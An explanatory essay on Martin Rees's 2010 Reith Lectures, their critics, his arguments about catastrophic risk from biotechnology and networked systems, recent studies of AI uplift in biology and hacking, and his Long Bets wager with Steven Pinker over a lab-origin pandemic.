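# Martin Rees's 2010 Reith Lectures and the risk of technological catastrophe

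## The four lectures and how they were received

In June 2010 the British cosmologist Martin Rees gave four lectures on BBC radio under the title "Scientific Horizons". They covered what scientists owe the public, the threats facing humanity this century, the questions science may never answer, and the money and schooling that research needs.

When he gave the lectures, Rees was President of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, which turned 350 that year. He was also Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, a non-party member of the House of Lords, and Astronomer Royal, a title he held from 1995 to 2025. Palladium's *The Institutions of Science With Lord Martin Rees* (2022) credits his research with helping to disprove the Steady State theory, in which the universe had no beginning, and with improving models of how galaxies form. According to Prospect's February 2010 profile, *Cosmic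 man*, he had also long been active in Pugwash, a movement that grew up in the 1950s in response to nuclear weapons.

The BBC began the Reith Lectures in 1948 in honour of John Reith, its first director-general, and each year invites a leading figure to give a series of talks on a matter of public interest. Bertrand Russell gave the first series, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, gave the 1953 series. Peter Coles, an astrophysicist at Cardiff, recounts this history in *A Reith Lecture*, written for his blog, telescoper, on the evening he heard Rees speak.

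### The lectures in order

"The Scientific Citizen" opened the series on Radio 4 on 1 June 2010. According to the Royal Society's *2010 Reith Lectures* (2010), the public turns to government and the media to explain the risks it faces, and Rees called on scientists to do more of the explaining. The BBC's ticket notice, which a Belfast blog copied in *Leith Lectures tickets* [sic] (2010), lists a recording on 11 May at the Radio Theatre in London. This must have been the first lecture, because the other three were given elsewhere.

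Rees delivered the second lecture, "Surviving the Century", on 13 May at the National Museum in Cardiff, with Coles in the audience, and it was broadcast on 8 June. Coles reported that it covered climate change, renewable energy, and the possibility of nuclear or biological terrorism. A podcast notice, *Reith Lectures 2010 (2)* (2010), raises the possibility that we will destroy ourselves through "bio-error or bio-terror", the accidental or deliberate release of something harmful. Rees called himself an optimist because he thought science could find solutions to the most pressing problems, but Coles sensed more pessimism about whether politics and economics would let anyone apply them. He seems to have heard correctly, because in the later book Rees finds "no scientific impediment" to a sustainable world beyond 2050 and blames "intractable politics and sociology" for his gloom. Primack (2012)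 quotes the passage at length in *From Here to Infinity*. Rees also told Matthews (2012), in *Questions and answers with Martin Rees*, that much of the book concerns food, resources and energy for the nine billion people he expected by 2050.

The BBC recorded the 15 June lecture, "What We'll Never Know", at the Royal Society. The notices for it mention no danger. Rees argued that some things will always lie beyond human comprehension and that people should accept this, while other things that nobody has yet dreamt of will come within reach. The programme listing, Ontelly's *What We'll Never Know* (2010), also includes a forecast that the outcome of the search for alien life would revolutionise our sense of ourselves within two decades.

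Rees gave the last lecture, "The Runaway World", at the Open University in Milton Keynes, and Radio 4 broadcast it on 22 June. (The ticket notice dates the recording "Thursday 18 May", but 18 May 2010 was a Tuesday, so either the day or the date is wrong.) The Royal Society's summary puts a warning against unrestrained technology first, while Global Player's *The Runaway World* (2010) focuses mostly on his plea for politicians to fund British research properly and for schools to draw young people into science, so that the country would not fall behind China and its neighbours. Both agree that Rees closed on the long term, which he illustrated with Ely Cathedral, near Cambridge. As he had explained to Prospect some months before, the cathedral's builders knew little beyond the surrounding fens and expected the world to end quite soon, yet they built something that is still part of the national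 heritage a thousand years later. We have longer horizons and far greater resources, he said, but are reluctant to think fifty years ahead.

Catastrophe took up one of the four lectures and part of another. Readers of *Our Final Century*, the 2003 book in which Rees gave civilisation even odds of getting through the century without a disastrous setback, might have expected a gloomier series. One reader of Coles's post did, and asked whether this was the same man who had written that we were likely to wipe ourselves out.

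### The scientific citizen

For Rees, a scientific citizen is a scientist who takes part in public debate about how society uses science. The blog post *First Reith Lecture* (2010) quotes parts of the lecture that explain his reasoning. Political decisions usually involve ethics, economics and social policy as well as science, and "in domains beyond their special expertise, scientists speak just as citizens". But scientists do have special obligations. They should care what becomes of their ideas, encourage benign applications, and resist dubious or threatening ones as far as they can. Rees thought this was growing more urgent because science makes possible more and more things that it would be unwise or wrong to do, and he said some doors are "best left closed". He believed that the public as a whole should have a say in which doors those are, and that scientists of every field and political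 persuasion should give the public what it needs to choose.

Rees wanted wide democratic discussion, based on better information than tabloid slogans, rather than rule by experts. The Register's *Royal astro-boffin to MPs* (2012) reports that when he went over some of the same ground with a committee of MPs in February 2012, he told them that "it's not just scientists who should decide these issues". He also wanted scientists to be active outside the laboratory. His models were the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Many of them were relieved to return to university life, he told Matthews, but they still worked to control the power they had helped unleash. The one he knew best was his friend Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, to whom he paid tribute in a memorial lecture, *Dark Material* (Rees, 2006). Rotblat helped to make the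 bomb and then campaigned against it for decades, almost until his death. Arms control is now a smaller part of the agenda, and Rees suggested that today's scientists could work through campaigning groups, blogging, journalism or party politics.

The model fits only part of the doctrine, though. Most of the Manhattan Project's physicists stayed until the bomb was built, and those who campaigned to control it did so afterwards. Rotblat was the exception. He left on grounds of conscience in late 1944, before the bomb was finished, but his departure did not stop the project. To keep a line of research closed, scientists would have to do what he did or object even earlier, when they can only guess at the danger but know that objecting will harm their careers.

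*First Reith Lecture* is a hostile review by a blogger who writes from a religious standpoint. The blogger found Rees very disappointing compared with the novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow, who gave a lecture called "The moral un-neutrality of science" in 1960. Snow held that the wish to find the truth is already a moral impulse, and so "scientists have a moral imperative to say what they know". He said expressly that their responsibility as citizens was not enough. The blogger argued that Rees hardly speaks of truth, but instead of open discussion and consensus, and so separates science from any ethics of its own. The blogger also asked where Rees offered any basis for a dialogue between science and religion.

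The review's first point has some merit. Snow's duty to speak binds anyone who has the knowledge, whatever the likely effect, while Rees's depends on consequences and is qualified by "as far as they can". But the review overstates the difference, since Rees does give scientists obligations that other citizens lack, and a consensus that has survived open criticism is hardly an alternative to truth. Rees also said more about religion in the series than the first lecture alone suggests. In *Martin Rees' Reith Lectures*, Gruen (2011), a favourable listener, picked out a passage in which Rees quoted Darwin's view that the subject is too profound for the human intellect, and added that some of Darwin's present-day disciples take a "glaringly different stance". Rees attends church but has no religious beliefs. He later told Matthews that many people, including scientists, draw their values from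 religion, and that he had no wish to insult them. He had already been called a "compliant Quisling" for denying that science and religion are enemies.

### What human brains may never grasp

Rees previewed the third lecture's theme in The Times the day before the series began. The strapline of that column, *We may never discover how the Universe ticks* (2010), raised the possibility that a posthuman species would have to work out the big questions. The Prospect profile gives the reasoning. Our brains evolved to cope with life on the African savannah some 200,000 years ago, and there is no particular reason they should be equipped to understand the deepest levels of reality. Some features of the world may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The obvious candidate is a theory uniting quantum mechanics, which describes atoms, with general relativity, which describes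 gravity. Rees thought that such a theory might come eventually, though nothing guarantees that a human mind could understand it.

He then adds astronomical time to the argument. Life on Earth has been evolving for some four billion years and the sun has about six billion left, so humans are an early stage of evolution, not its culmination. Creatures alive at the sun's death could differ from us as much as we differ from bacteria. This is why he told Matthews that science may "hit the buffers" and have to await a more intelligent species, "whether organic or silicon-based", meaning our distant biological successors or machines. The University of Oxford's summary of his 2011 Romanes Lecture, *The Limits of Science* (2011), refers to concepts that human brains cannot grasp "even computer-aided". The two statements are consistent if the machines would have to do the understanding themselves,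 since a calculation doesn't help a person who can't follow the answer.

The argument establishes only a possibility, which is usually all Rees claims in his own words. The chimpanzee comparison does not support the BBC's stronger "always". Brains that evolved on the savannah also mastered quantum theory and relativity, which were no use for hunting, so what a brain evolved to do evidently does not limit what it can understand. Rees grants that our getting so far is remarkable. Scientists disagreed on the question. In the comments under *Science as a Religion*, another telescoper post from that summer, Coles called it almost absurd to imagine that "our feeble monkey brains" could comprehend everything in nature, while a reader had supposed that most scientists believed the opposite.

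Rees told Prospect that there was a good chance of finding evidence of alien life quite soon, but he was less confident about finding intelligent life. He said that searches look for beings with mathematics and technology something like ours, and that very different minds "could be staring us in the face" without our recognising them. He also accepted that we might be alone, and did not want huge sums spent on the search. His view was much more cautious than the prediction in the listing of a revolution within twenty years.

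### From broadcast to book

Rees turned the lectures into a book, *From Here to Infinity*, which has two versions. Profile Books published the British edition, subtitled "Scientific Horizons", in April 2011, with four chapters, an introduction and a conclusion. Norton published the American edition, subtitled "A Vision for the Future of Science", in June 2012. Rees told Matthews that his first drafts of the lectures had been too long for the broadcast time limit, and that each talk had to be self-contained because he gave each to a live audience in a different place. By his account, the book keeps the basic structure but is more than twice as long, because he restored what he had cut and expanded the text in response to listeners. He then altered the American edition substantially for its readers. A sentence from the book is therefore poor evidence of what he said on the radio, unless something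 else confirms it. Some of the text certainly dates from the time of the lectures, because the book's claim that it is "a cultural deprivation" not to appreciate modern cosmology and Darwinian evolution had already appeared, almost word for word, in the Times column.

Reviewers mostly admired the book and read it as being about science and the public. The Bassetti Foundation's *From Here to Infinity* (2011) describes it as a call to arms on ethics and public involvement, and Publishers Weekly's *From Here to Infinity* gives its main thesis as the need for scientists, politicians and laypeople to talk to one another. Joel Primack, an astrophysicist who had written two papers with Rees, thought it the best brief summary of Rees's views available, but he found only "vision fragments" in it, not a unified "vision for the future of science". His criticism is fair to the book but a little unfair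 to the lectures, because only the book's American subtitle promises a vision, and four talks that must each stand alone will not add up to a single argument. Coles had already noticed the looseness when he attended in Cardiff, and called the overall title "pretty vague".

### Simon Jenkins and the charge of faith

The fiercest response was Simon Jenkins's column in The Guardian on 24 June, two days after the last broadcast. Jenkins attacked Rees for using the lectures to defend the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, as the cell biologist Jennifer Rohn recounts in *In which evil boffins seek revenge* (2010). He also called a new medical research centre in London a cathedral of science, "justified by faith, not reason", and accused the BBC of cramming its airwaves with science. *Royal Society president receives a witty defence* (Dacey, 2010) quotes his complaint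 that Rees could not admit that the collider's £7 billion and thousands of scientists might have done more good in energy research. Jenkins wrote that politicians must have priorities, but "scientists do not do priorities. They just want money."

Most of the replies were jokes. The particle physicist Jon Butterworth wrote a parody of Jenkins, Rohn proposed a day of parodies, and about two dozen bloggers took part on Monday 28 June. According to Dacey, Butterworth defended the tactic by arguing that outrage would only seem to confirm that scientists think themselves above criticism. One commenter on Rohn's post thought some of the pieces were too personal. Rohn also answered the charge of cramming with a count from the BBC's online catalogue, which that day listed 70 factual programmes under science and nature, including wildlife, and 122 under arts, culture and media.

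Coles also wrote a serious answer, "The Song of the Lyre Bird", now in telescoper's *Archive for Simon Jenkins*. He pointed out that many countries share the collider's cost and that each British taxpayer pays about the price of a cup of coffee a year. But he was uneasy with Rees's on-air argument that physics pays for itself through spin-offs such as television and the internet. He asked why, if medical spin-offs justify particle physics, the money shouldn't go to medical research instead. He preferred to argue that people are curious and that the state should support science for the same reason it supports the arts.

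Despite the jokes, Coles conceded something to Jenkins. In a comment on Coles's post *Spoof Positive?* (2010), the cosmologist John Peacock argued that the column, though intemperate, contained a serious question about priorities. Physics was full of interesting problems around 1940, he said, and a generation of physicists put them aside for the Manhattan Project. If the world now faces a crisis over oil and carbon dioxide, should physicists not be pressing for a Manhattan Project on sustainable energy, and joining it? Coles agreed that more of them should work on energy and the environment, but said it was difficult to find time to become expert enough to make a real impact. Peacock's question is awkward for Rees in particular, because it draws on what Rees's own heroes did during the war rather than what they did after it.

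The charge of religion is weaker, because Rees had just spent a lecture on what science may never explain and had described its method as organised scepticism. Coles argued in *Science as a Religion* that science differs from religion because it is a process of investigation and not a collection of truths. Yet he thought the image of the scientist as priest had some basis, because too many scientists are too certain of things that are far from proven, and some push one-sided results into the media as they compete for grants. Nothing in the surviving accounts of the lectures shows Rees doing that. Jenkins was right, however, that Rees ended a series on the duties of scientists by asking the government to fund them.

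## How new technology could cause a catastrophe

Rees argues that technology is giving small groups, and eventually individuals, the power to cause massive disruption, and that the rest of the world would struggle to prevent it. Biotechnology and computing require no conspicuous equipment, and people can do harm with them by accident as well as on purpose. Electricity grids, finance, transport and supply chains then spread a local failure much further. No government can enforce rules on such technology everywhere, and few people prepare for these disasters because they neglect risks that are unlikely in any one year.

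Rees made most of these points in his 2006 memorial lecture for Joseph Rotblat. By July 2008, when he addressed the Ditchley Foundation in *The Next Half-Century* (Rees, 2008), he had added the dependence on networks and the denial of extreme risks. It is less certain how much of this he broadcast in 2010. Chartable's podcast listing for *Surviving the Century* is mostly about climate, population and energy, with one sentence on fanatics who might abuse new technologies. Together with the notice about "bio-error or bio-terror", it confirms that he covered small groups and accidents. For networks and denial, the best later evidence is the 2012 edition of the book and his December 2012 interview with Matthews.

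The catastrophe Rees has in mind is usually a severe setback to civilisation. This is less serious than an existential risk, which could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Around the time of the lectures, he told an interviewer in the Open University's *Surviving the 21st Century* that humanity was very unlikely to be wiped out but might suffer setbacks. In a Harvard lecture in November 2014, published in the New Statesman, he called such disasters extreme but "strictly speaking not 'existential'". But in a 2013 editorial, extracted that year in CSER's *Denial of Catastrophic Risks*, he used "existential risks" for the misuse of technology in general.

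### Power without conspicuous equipment

Building a nuclear weapon requires large, special-purpose facilities, which inspectors can look for. In the Rotblat lecture, Rees said that biological and cyber attacks need no such facilities and that the techniques would be "accessible to millions". He adds in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article he wrote with Pinker, a psychologist, that biotechnology is small in scale and dual-use, meaning that the same equipment and knowledge serve good and harmful ends. Some people already practise it as a hobby.

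The contrast in equipment is sound, but a project needs more than equipment. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and it is difficult to write down. Rees also doesn't say when the ability will spread. In 2006 he said that millions would have it, and in the Harvard lecture eight years later he said that millions would "one day" be able to misuse biotechnology, as they could already misuse computing.

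AI might supply the missing skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that have both medical and harmful uses. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

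The people with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but a very large one looks unlikely for those models. Later models are considerably better, and the trial can't show what a novice could do with them. Its completion rates also don't measure anyone's chance of making a weapon, since the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and no need to hide.

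The evidence from hacking is much more favourable to Rees. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, almost all of them without human direction. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and one had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic concluded that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit such flaws had fallen dramatically.

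A company has reasons to describe its product as formidable, so outside checks matter. The most thorough is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on about fifteen tests, which mostly measure the ability to exploit flaws. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library.

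The British government's AI Security Institute also found that Claude Mythos Preview did better than earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages, according to its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But the testers could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the technology site Digit.

AI probably made more difference in hacking than in laboratory work because hacking takes place entirely on computers. A model can carry out a hack from start to finish, but in a laboratory it can only advise a person, who may lack the manual skill to do the work. A small group with such a model therefore needs much less hacking skill of its own.

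However, Mythos Preview does not quite fit Rees's picture of tools accessible to millions. Anthropic controlled access and gave it first to roughly 50 organisations for defensive work, so defenders had it before attackers did. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it opened three tiers of access for vetted security professionals. But Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people with no commitment to safety. How much harm follows will depend on how many flaws defenders have repaired by then.

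### Accidents and arsonists

Rees often shortens the two dangers to "error or terror", and he does not think terror requires an organised network. In the Rotblat lecture he imagined a loner with "the mindset of an arsonist", like the people who write computer viruses, and warned that a technical education does not guarantee balanced judgement. At Harvard in 2014, he said that extremist groups with definite political aims are unlikely to release a pathogen, because nobody can predict what it will do. He was most afraid of a fanatic who believes that there are too many people on the planet.

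This is psychologically plausible, but it weakens the argument that terrorists could cause a catastrophe. The groups with the most money and members have a reason to hold back, while a loner without that reason lacks colleagues who could do what he can't. Pinker makes a version of this objection in his dispute with Rees.

Accidents require no malice, and the people who have them are usually skilled. Rees and Pinker point out that many hundreds of laboratories study or modify dangerous pathogens, and that a leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey caused a serious outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007. They also describe the argument over "gain-of-function" experiments, in which researchers make a virus more dangerous to prepare for natural mutations. The American government stopped funding these experiments in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. In his Harvard lecture, soon after the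 ban began, Rees attributed it partly to fear of helping terrorists and partly to fear of bioerror in laboratories with lower standards.

The foot-and-mouth leak at Pirbright is good evidence that established laboratories have accidents, but because the disease affects livestock, it is little evidence of how far a human disease would spread. Accidents should also be easier to control than terrorism, because governments know where most of these laboratories are and can inspect them. Rees and Pinker both want tighter security and independent monitoring at these laboratories.

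### How a local failure spreads

In 2006 Rees worried mainly about the psychological effect of local incidents, because the media would spread the news and everyone would fear a repetition. Two years later, at Ditchley, he emphasised physical dependence on electricity grids, air traffic control, the internet and just-in-time delivery, in which goods arrive as shops need them instead of waiting in a warehouse. By 2012, when he spoke to Matthews, he had added international finance. Unless such networks are highly resilient, he said, breakdowns "cascading through the system" could outweigh their benefits.

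Modern networks save money by keeping little in reserve, and they rely on one another. A city stops working without electricity, and its supermarket shelves are empty within days if deliveries fail. In a mild example in spring 2010, volcanic ash grounded aircraft across Europe. Rees told the Open University that a volcano of modest size could now disrupt life because people depend on flying, and that nobody had settled in advance how much dust was acceptable. Some of the disruption was therefore due to poor preparation, which governments can correct.

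The ash and the 2008 financial crisis both support Rees's claim that trouble spreads, but society didn't collapse in either case. At Harvard he went further, saying that a modern society could break down as soon as its hospitals overflowed, when the fatality rate was still a fraction of one per cent. He contrasted this with English villages, which kept functioning when the Black Death killed half their people. Covid-19 later overwhelmed hospitals in several countries, but those countries kept their electricity and food supplies. Rees seems to have underestimated how well rich societies can improvise, although a disease that killed more people of working age would be a harder test.

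Connections can also help with defence. In an interview for *Observer*, Tucker (2019) asked Rees whether an interconnected world might be easier to monitor. Rees replied that inspectors can check compliance with nuclear rules, but that governments have had little success in enforcing drug or tax laws globally. His answer deals with catching offenders and leaves out detecting outbreaks, though he had said at Ditchley that the spread of a pandemic may depend on how quickly a poultry farmer in Vietnam can report a strange sickness.

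### Rules that nobody can enforce everywhere

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves. In 1975 leading molecular biologists agreed at Asilomar, California, to hold off on certain experiments with gene-splicing, then a new technique. In the Rotblat lecture Rees doubted that this would work again, because there were now far more researchers and more intense commercial competition. If one country imposed rules alone, he said, its most dynamic scientists would move to a more permissive one, as some stem cell researchers were already doing. In 2008 he added that regulations might prove "as hard to enforce as the drug laws".

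His view later hardened. In 2006 he had described the belief that anything possible will be done somewhere, whatever the law, and called it "exceedingly dangerous" whether true or false, because it leads to despair and discourages people from trying. At Harvard he stated the same belief as his own: "Whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere." He repeated it four years later in Undark's *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future*. In the article with Pinker, this becomes only a "risk" that someone will do it, which is much easier to defend.

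The comparison with drugs is only partly apt. Drug laws fail because millions of people want to buy drugs and others can make a living by selling them. Hardly anyone wants an epidemic, so there is no comparable market for one. But a rule against releasing pathogens fails if even one person gets through, whereas a drug law succeeds if it stops most of the trade. Rees is right that no rule can eliminate the danger, but an imperfect rule might still reduce it substantially.

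### A worked example

An example with invented numbers, which are not Rees's, makes the disagreement clearer. If a million people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year, there will be one attempt a year on average. If the attempts are independent and nothing changes for a century, the danger over that century depends only on how likely each attempt is to succeed.

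| Share of attempts that succeed | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1% | about 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0.1% | about 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.01% | about 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.001% | about 0.1% |

The top row's chance of a catastrophe within a century is one minus the chance of getting through a hundred years without one, or 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is about 63%. Two people could agree on how many others have the means and how many would try, but assume different success rates. One could then conclude that we are almost certainly safe, and the other that a catastrophe is more likely than not. Nobody knows which row is right. A success rate this low is very hard to estimate from experience, because even several decades without a catastrophe are compatible with every row.

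Whether attempts are independent matters almost as much. Suppose successes come in bursts of ten, because people copy a method that has worked. The average in the top row is still one success a century, but bursts come only once in a thousand years on average, so the chance that a given century contains one drops from 63% to about 10%. A century that does contain one is correspondingly worse. Failed attempts can also change the success rate, which rises over time if would-be attackers learn from each failure and falls if an early failure frightens governments into action.

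Safeguards can reduce the risk even if they don't stop everyone. If better laboratory security and screening made success ten times less likely, the century's risk in the top row of the table would fall from 63% to about 10%.

### Why people neglect unlikely disasters

Rees argues that nobody has dealt with these dangers because people worry about train crashes and carcinogens in food but ignore much larger threats that have not yet materialised. In the 2012 book, as Primack quotes it, he writes that "we are in denial about low-probability, high-consequence events", such as the financial crash and, potentially, a lethal pandemic.

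His remedy is to reason as insurers do and multiply the probability of a disaster by its cost. In 2008 he applied this to pandemics, which could kill tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. At Harvard he applied it to asteroids and concluded that protection was worth a billion dollars a year. The method works well for asteroids because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. There is no such record for engineered diseases, so someone must first choose a probability from the table.

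Another of Rees's arguments does not depend on an exact probability. When early steam boilers exploded, people died horribly, but the damage had an upper limit. Rees told the Ditchley audience that some new risks could have consequences so widespread that "even a tiny probability is unacceptable". He does not apply this literally, which would rule out a great deal of research, since almost nobody can prove that a danger is zero. In 2006 he had called it naive to put the brakes on whole areas of science, and in the Harvard lecture he warned of "the hidden cost of saying no". He is more persuasive when he says that the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable, which is a reason to study a danger before deciding how much to spend on it.

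### Slow pressures and sudden shocks

Rees distinguishes these dangers from environmental ones, although his second Reith lecture covered both. Climate change and the loss of species are, as he put it at Harvard, "long-term and insidious". They result from the combined demands of billions of people, few of whom intend any harm, and scientists can measure them as they build up. Misused technology may do its damage in days, with little warning, and a few people could be enough to cause it.

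Partial success therefore helps more with climate change than with biotechnology. Warming will be smaller if most countries cut their emissions, even though some refuse, whereas one irresponsible biologist may still cause the whole disaster when most others behave responsibly. Climate change is difficult in other ways, because carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever people emit it, and the worst effects may be a century or more away.

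The distinction isn't perfect. Slow pressure can push an ecosystem or a weather pattern past a tipping point, after which it changes abruptly. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, would also let small groups alter the climate. In a September 2013 speech, published by The Conversation as *Astronomer Royal on science, environment and the future*, Rees found it "scary" that a single nation, or even a single corporation, might be able to afford it.

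### Technological optimism, political pessimism

Despite these risks, Rees calls himself a techno-optimist, though he has the doubts about politics that Coles heard in Cardiff. In the Rotblat lecture he said that information technology, miniaturisation and biotechnology use little energy or raw material and improve lives in poor countries as well as rich ones. In the 2013 speech he said "it's hard not to be a political pessimist". He told Undark that technology could already provide a good life for everyone alive, and that the gap between how things are and how they could be was wider than ever.

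As evidence for his pessimism, he pointed out at Ditchley that most rich countries gave far less in overseas aid than the United Nations' target of 0.7% of national income, although the need was obvious. He thought this was a bad sign for whether they would pay to cut emissions, which is usually estimated to cost about 1% and has benefits that are harder to see. Politicians also answer to voters who live nearby and who vote again in a few years.

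This explains inaction on poverty and the climate better than it explains the danger from small groups. In *Astrophysicist Martin Rees*, Philps (2019) asked Rees what the combination meant if technical advances themselves caused the trouble. Rees first described the gap between the good uses of technology and its actual uses, then turned to small groups and a growing tension between privacy, liberty and security. That tension would remain even if politicians were far-sighted and generous. Rees had said in 2006 that the risk from individuals would be hard to eliminate "even with very intrusive surveillance", so on this point he is pessimistic about the technology as well as the politics.

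## Rees's odds and his bet with Steven Pinker

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees gave civilisation about even odds of getting through the twenty-first century, a forecast nobody can check until 2100. He also used Long Bets, a website where people stake money on long-range predictions, to predict a man-made biological disaster by the end of 2020. That prediction led to a bet with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, which became very hard to settle once Covid-19 arrived.

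### What the fifty-fifty estimate means

Accounts of the book differ on what has a 50% chance of happening. In some summaries, it is human extinction. In February 2010, Prospect's interviewer took it to be the end of "our civilisation" and added that Rees stood by the figure. Primack, in his 2012 review, described the 50% as the chance of avoiding "a disastrous setback".

Rees told the Open University around the time of the lectures that humanity was very unlikely to be wiped out, so his estimate is best read as the chance of a catastrophic setback to civilisation rather than extinction.

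The book's titles probably encouraged the gloomier reading. Rees's working title was *Our Final Century?*, but according to Primack the British publisher removed the question mark. The American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*, a change Rees attributed to the American public's impatience.

A 50% chance of disaster over a century is equivalent to a constant risk of only about 0.7% a year, or roughly one chance in 145, since (1 − 0.0069)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5. At that rate, the chance of no disaster between 2003 and 2026 would be 85%, compared with 98% if the risk were a tenth as large. The years since the book came out therefore provide very little evidence about whether Rees was right. The constant rate is a simplification, because he expects the danger to grow as technology becomes more powerful and more people can use it.

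Primack rightly says that Rees "conjectured" the 50% figure, which is a personal judgement of all the risks together. Rees had no record of past collapses of a global technological civilisation to work from, and a calculation would not have helped much when nobody knows, even to within a factor of a hundred, how likely an attempt at catastrophe is to succeed. The figure is a measure of how worried a well-informed person was. Rees was surprised by how many of his colleagues thought a catastrophe more likely than he did, but their views add little support, because they were presumably guessing too, and people who discuss catastrophe with the author of *Our Final Century* are not a random sample of scientists.

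### The bet and its terms

The prediction on Long Bets was much more precise. Rees bet that a single case of bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. The terms counted people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead. Such an event would be terrible but far short of a setback to civilisation, so Rees could lose the bet and still be right about his odds for the century.

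Pinker had written two books on the long decline of violence, poverty and disease. He accepted the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings to go to charity. He and Rees later wrote in a joint account that Rees "fervently hoped to lose".

The bet's late start favoured Pinker. Rees first wrote about these hazards in 2002. If he thought then that the event had a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2020, with the same risk every year, he was assuming an annual risk of about 3.8%. At that rate, with at most four years left when the bet began, his chance of winning had fallen to about 14%.

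Covid-19 easily passed the threshold. Ridley, a science writer who is friends with both men, counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But Rees had worded the prediction to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. The outcome of the bet therefore depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory.

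When the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021, Rees and Pinker conferred by email. Most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner. But both men felt nobody could dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they agreed at once to wait. By June, they were glad they had. The journalist Nicholas Wade had pointed out that the institute was altering viruses to make them more dangerous, that three of its workers had fallen ill in autumn 2019, and that nobody had found a plausible animal source. They still reported that most experts favoured an animal origin, and warned that their bet might never be settled.

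Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, explained that his bet with Rees had become "too-vague-to-settle", so they took a fixed criterion and a deadline from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which a user called Tamay had opened in February 2020. In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had judged a laboratory origin for Covid-19 more likely than not.

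In December 2024 Ridley, who favours the laboratory theory, went through the list and found no agency likely to endorse that theory. The American, European, Canadian, Japanese, Korean, Singaporean, Hong Kong and German agencies had taken no position. He thought China's would never blame a Chinese laboratory and expected the World Health Organization (WHO) to follow China's lead. The last agency, Public Health England, no longer existed. As Ridley expected, Metaculus resolved the question as "No", with a date of 2 January 2025, so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

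Pinker won the bet under the rule the two men had chosen, although both leaned towards the explanation under which Rees should have won. When Ridley asked him what had really happened, Pinker said he was uncertain but would "go with .6 for the lab leak". Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a laboratory. In his letter, Pinker accepted that winning "does not resolve the scientific question". He said that Ridley and the biologist Alina Chan had moved him towards a leak, while Peter Miller, who argues for an animal origin, had given him reasons to doubt it.

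The rule reasonably counted silence from the agencies for Pinker, since someone who predicts an unusual event normally has to show that it happened. But the result then depended on whether health agencies were willing to commit themselves, which is only loosely related to where the virus came from. It also depended on which agencies were listed. The FBI and the US Department of Energy had both concluded before the deadline that a laboratory was the most likely source, so Rees would have won on the same evidence if the list had included them.

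Ridley also reports that Rees said, "I hope we never do find out what happened in Wuhan." Rees feared that proof of a culprit would worsen relations between America and China. In their joint article, he and Pinker added that proof of a leak might turn people against science and lead to crippling regulation. These fears are reasonable, but the remark is hard to reconcile with Rees's ideal of the scientific citizen. He wants the public to decide which research is too dangerous, and it can hardly do so without knowing whether research has already caused a pandemic.

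### Where the origin question stands

Neither side has proved its case. In June 2025 a group of 27 experts convened by the WHO concluded that "the weight of available evidence" suggested a natural spillover, directly from bats or through another animal. But the WHO (2025) also said that all hypotheses remained open, because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety in the city's laboratories. This public complaint about China doesn't fit Ridley's picture of the WHO very well. The group's chair, Marietjie Venter, said that the group could not get the data it needed to evaluate a laboratory accident, according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19's Origin* (2025). A natural origin is better supported partly because nobody outside China has been able to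 investigate a laboratory accident properly.

By contrast, American officials lean towards a laboratory origin. In January 2025 the CIA judged it more likely, but with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had reanalysed existing evidence, had nothing new, and still considered both explanations plausible. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin, a much stronger claim than the CIA's.

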